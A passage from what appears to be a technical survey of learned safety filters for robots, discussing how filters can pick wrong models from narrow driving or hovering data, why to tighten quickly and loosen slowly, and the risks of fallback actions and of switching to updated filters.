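Suppose a filter chooses between two models of the car, a dry-road model with a braking limit of 8 m/s² and a wet-road model with a limit of 4 m/s². The task policy, fine-tuned for comfort, never brakes harder than 2 m/s². The tyres can deliver that in any weather, so both models predict ordinary driving equally well. A filter that picks the single best-fitting model therefore has no basis for choosing between them, however much ordinary driving it observes. If it picks the dry-road model when the road is wet, the error will show only during an emergency stop, when the filter has already braked too late.

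AL-Sunni and colleagues give this problem as a reason for keeping several models. With a suitable tolerance, the filter keeps both models of the car and enforces the wet-road distance of 12.5 m. A short window creates another problem if the car does brake hard once and slides. The filter keeps the evidence against the dry-road model for only a tenth of a second after the driver system releases the brakes, and then both models fit again.

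Data from a narrow range of actions can also lead to a wrong correction. Suppose a drone's motors have lost 10% of their thrust. To hover, it must command enough thrust for an upward acceleration of 10.9 m/s² to get the 9.8 m/s² that cancels gravity. A filter that attributes the missing 1.1 m/s² to a steady downward wind will predict hovering perfectly. But at full thrust, which should give 19.6 m/s², the loss is almost 2 m/s². If the drone is descending at 5 m/s, the filter predicts that it can stop within 1.44 m, when it needs 1.59 m. The error appears only in this emergency manoeuvre, which the task policy never performs. Kushwaha and Biron found a real case of this kind, in which their model gave one of a drone's motors an effect in the wrong direction.

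Repeated measurements can make such a wrong estimate look certain. In Fisac and colleagues' method, the estimated uncertainty between full recalculations depends on where the robot took its measurements, not on their values. Many readings from steady hovering would therefore narrow the range around 1.1 m/s², even though they contain no information about full thrust.

A filter that prevents failures also keeps them out of its own future data, which is why FAITH retains old unsafe transitions. Eisele and colleagues instead start many of the filter's practice runs in the model from states shortly before earlier simulated failures. The cart failed more often without this and a similar emphasis on high-reward states. Practice in a model avoids real accidents, but it cannot teach the filter about hazards missing from the model.

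The most direct remedy is to collect the missing data on purpose. The car could brake hard for a moment on an empty stretch of road, and the drone could briefly use full thrust at a safe height. Such tests take time and reduce comfort, so training a policy only for reward does not encourage them. The designer would have to schedule them separately and repeat them whenever conditions might have changed.

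### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Tightening a filter unnecessarily slows the robot, but loosening it wrongly can destroy the robot, so it is reasonable to tighten after a few surprising measurements and to require much more evidence before loosening. If 300 independent emergency stops on the current road surface all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that surface is below about 1%. The count has to restart when the surface changes.

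The cautious version of RefineCBF follows this order by shrinking the safe set until it is valid before letting it grow. The selection method of AL-Sunni and colleagues can drop a pessimistic model from the filter as quickly as it added it. A designer could instead keep such a model for some seconds after it last fitted the data well. In the simulation with reversing winds, this would probably have kept the drone further from the obstacles, and might have left it too little room between them.

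Even so, tightening the filter does not always make a robot safer. Each additional model or wider disturbance range removes permitted actions, and at some point none may be left, so the filter needs something else to execute. AL-Sunni and colleagues' implementation executes the task controller's unfiltered command, which removes the protection when the situation is most doubtful. Every collision they observed with the adaptive filters followed such a case. Li and colleagues' filter does the same if the required correction is very large, on the reasoning that the model is then probably wrong.

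Fisac and colleagues instead designed their safety controller to apply its strongest action in such a case. A smaller correction would satisfy the theory, but the strongest action gives the greatest expected gain in safety if the model is wrong. This is worth doing even without a guarantee. When it is already too late for the car on the wet road to stop, braking at once still makes the collision slower than waiting until the dry-road limit to brake.

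Installing an updated filter also carries some risk. Dyna-SAuR tests each new filter before using it, but it runs the test in the same learned model that it used to train the filter, so the test cannot reveal an error in that model. Running the old and new filters together and allowing only the actions that both accept can also fail, as simulations by Tonkens and colleagues show. Two obstacles each had a valid barrier function, but the robot could not come to a complete stop, and in some states between the obstacles it could satisfy either condition but not both. Simply combining the two conditions led to collisions. It is safer to use one filter at a time and switch to the new one when the robot is in a state that both safe sets contain. If the new filter is valid, its guarantee holds from the switch onward.
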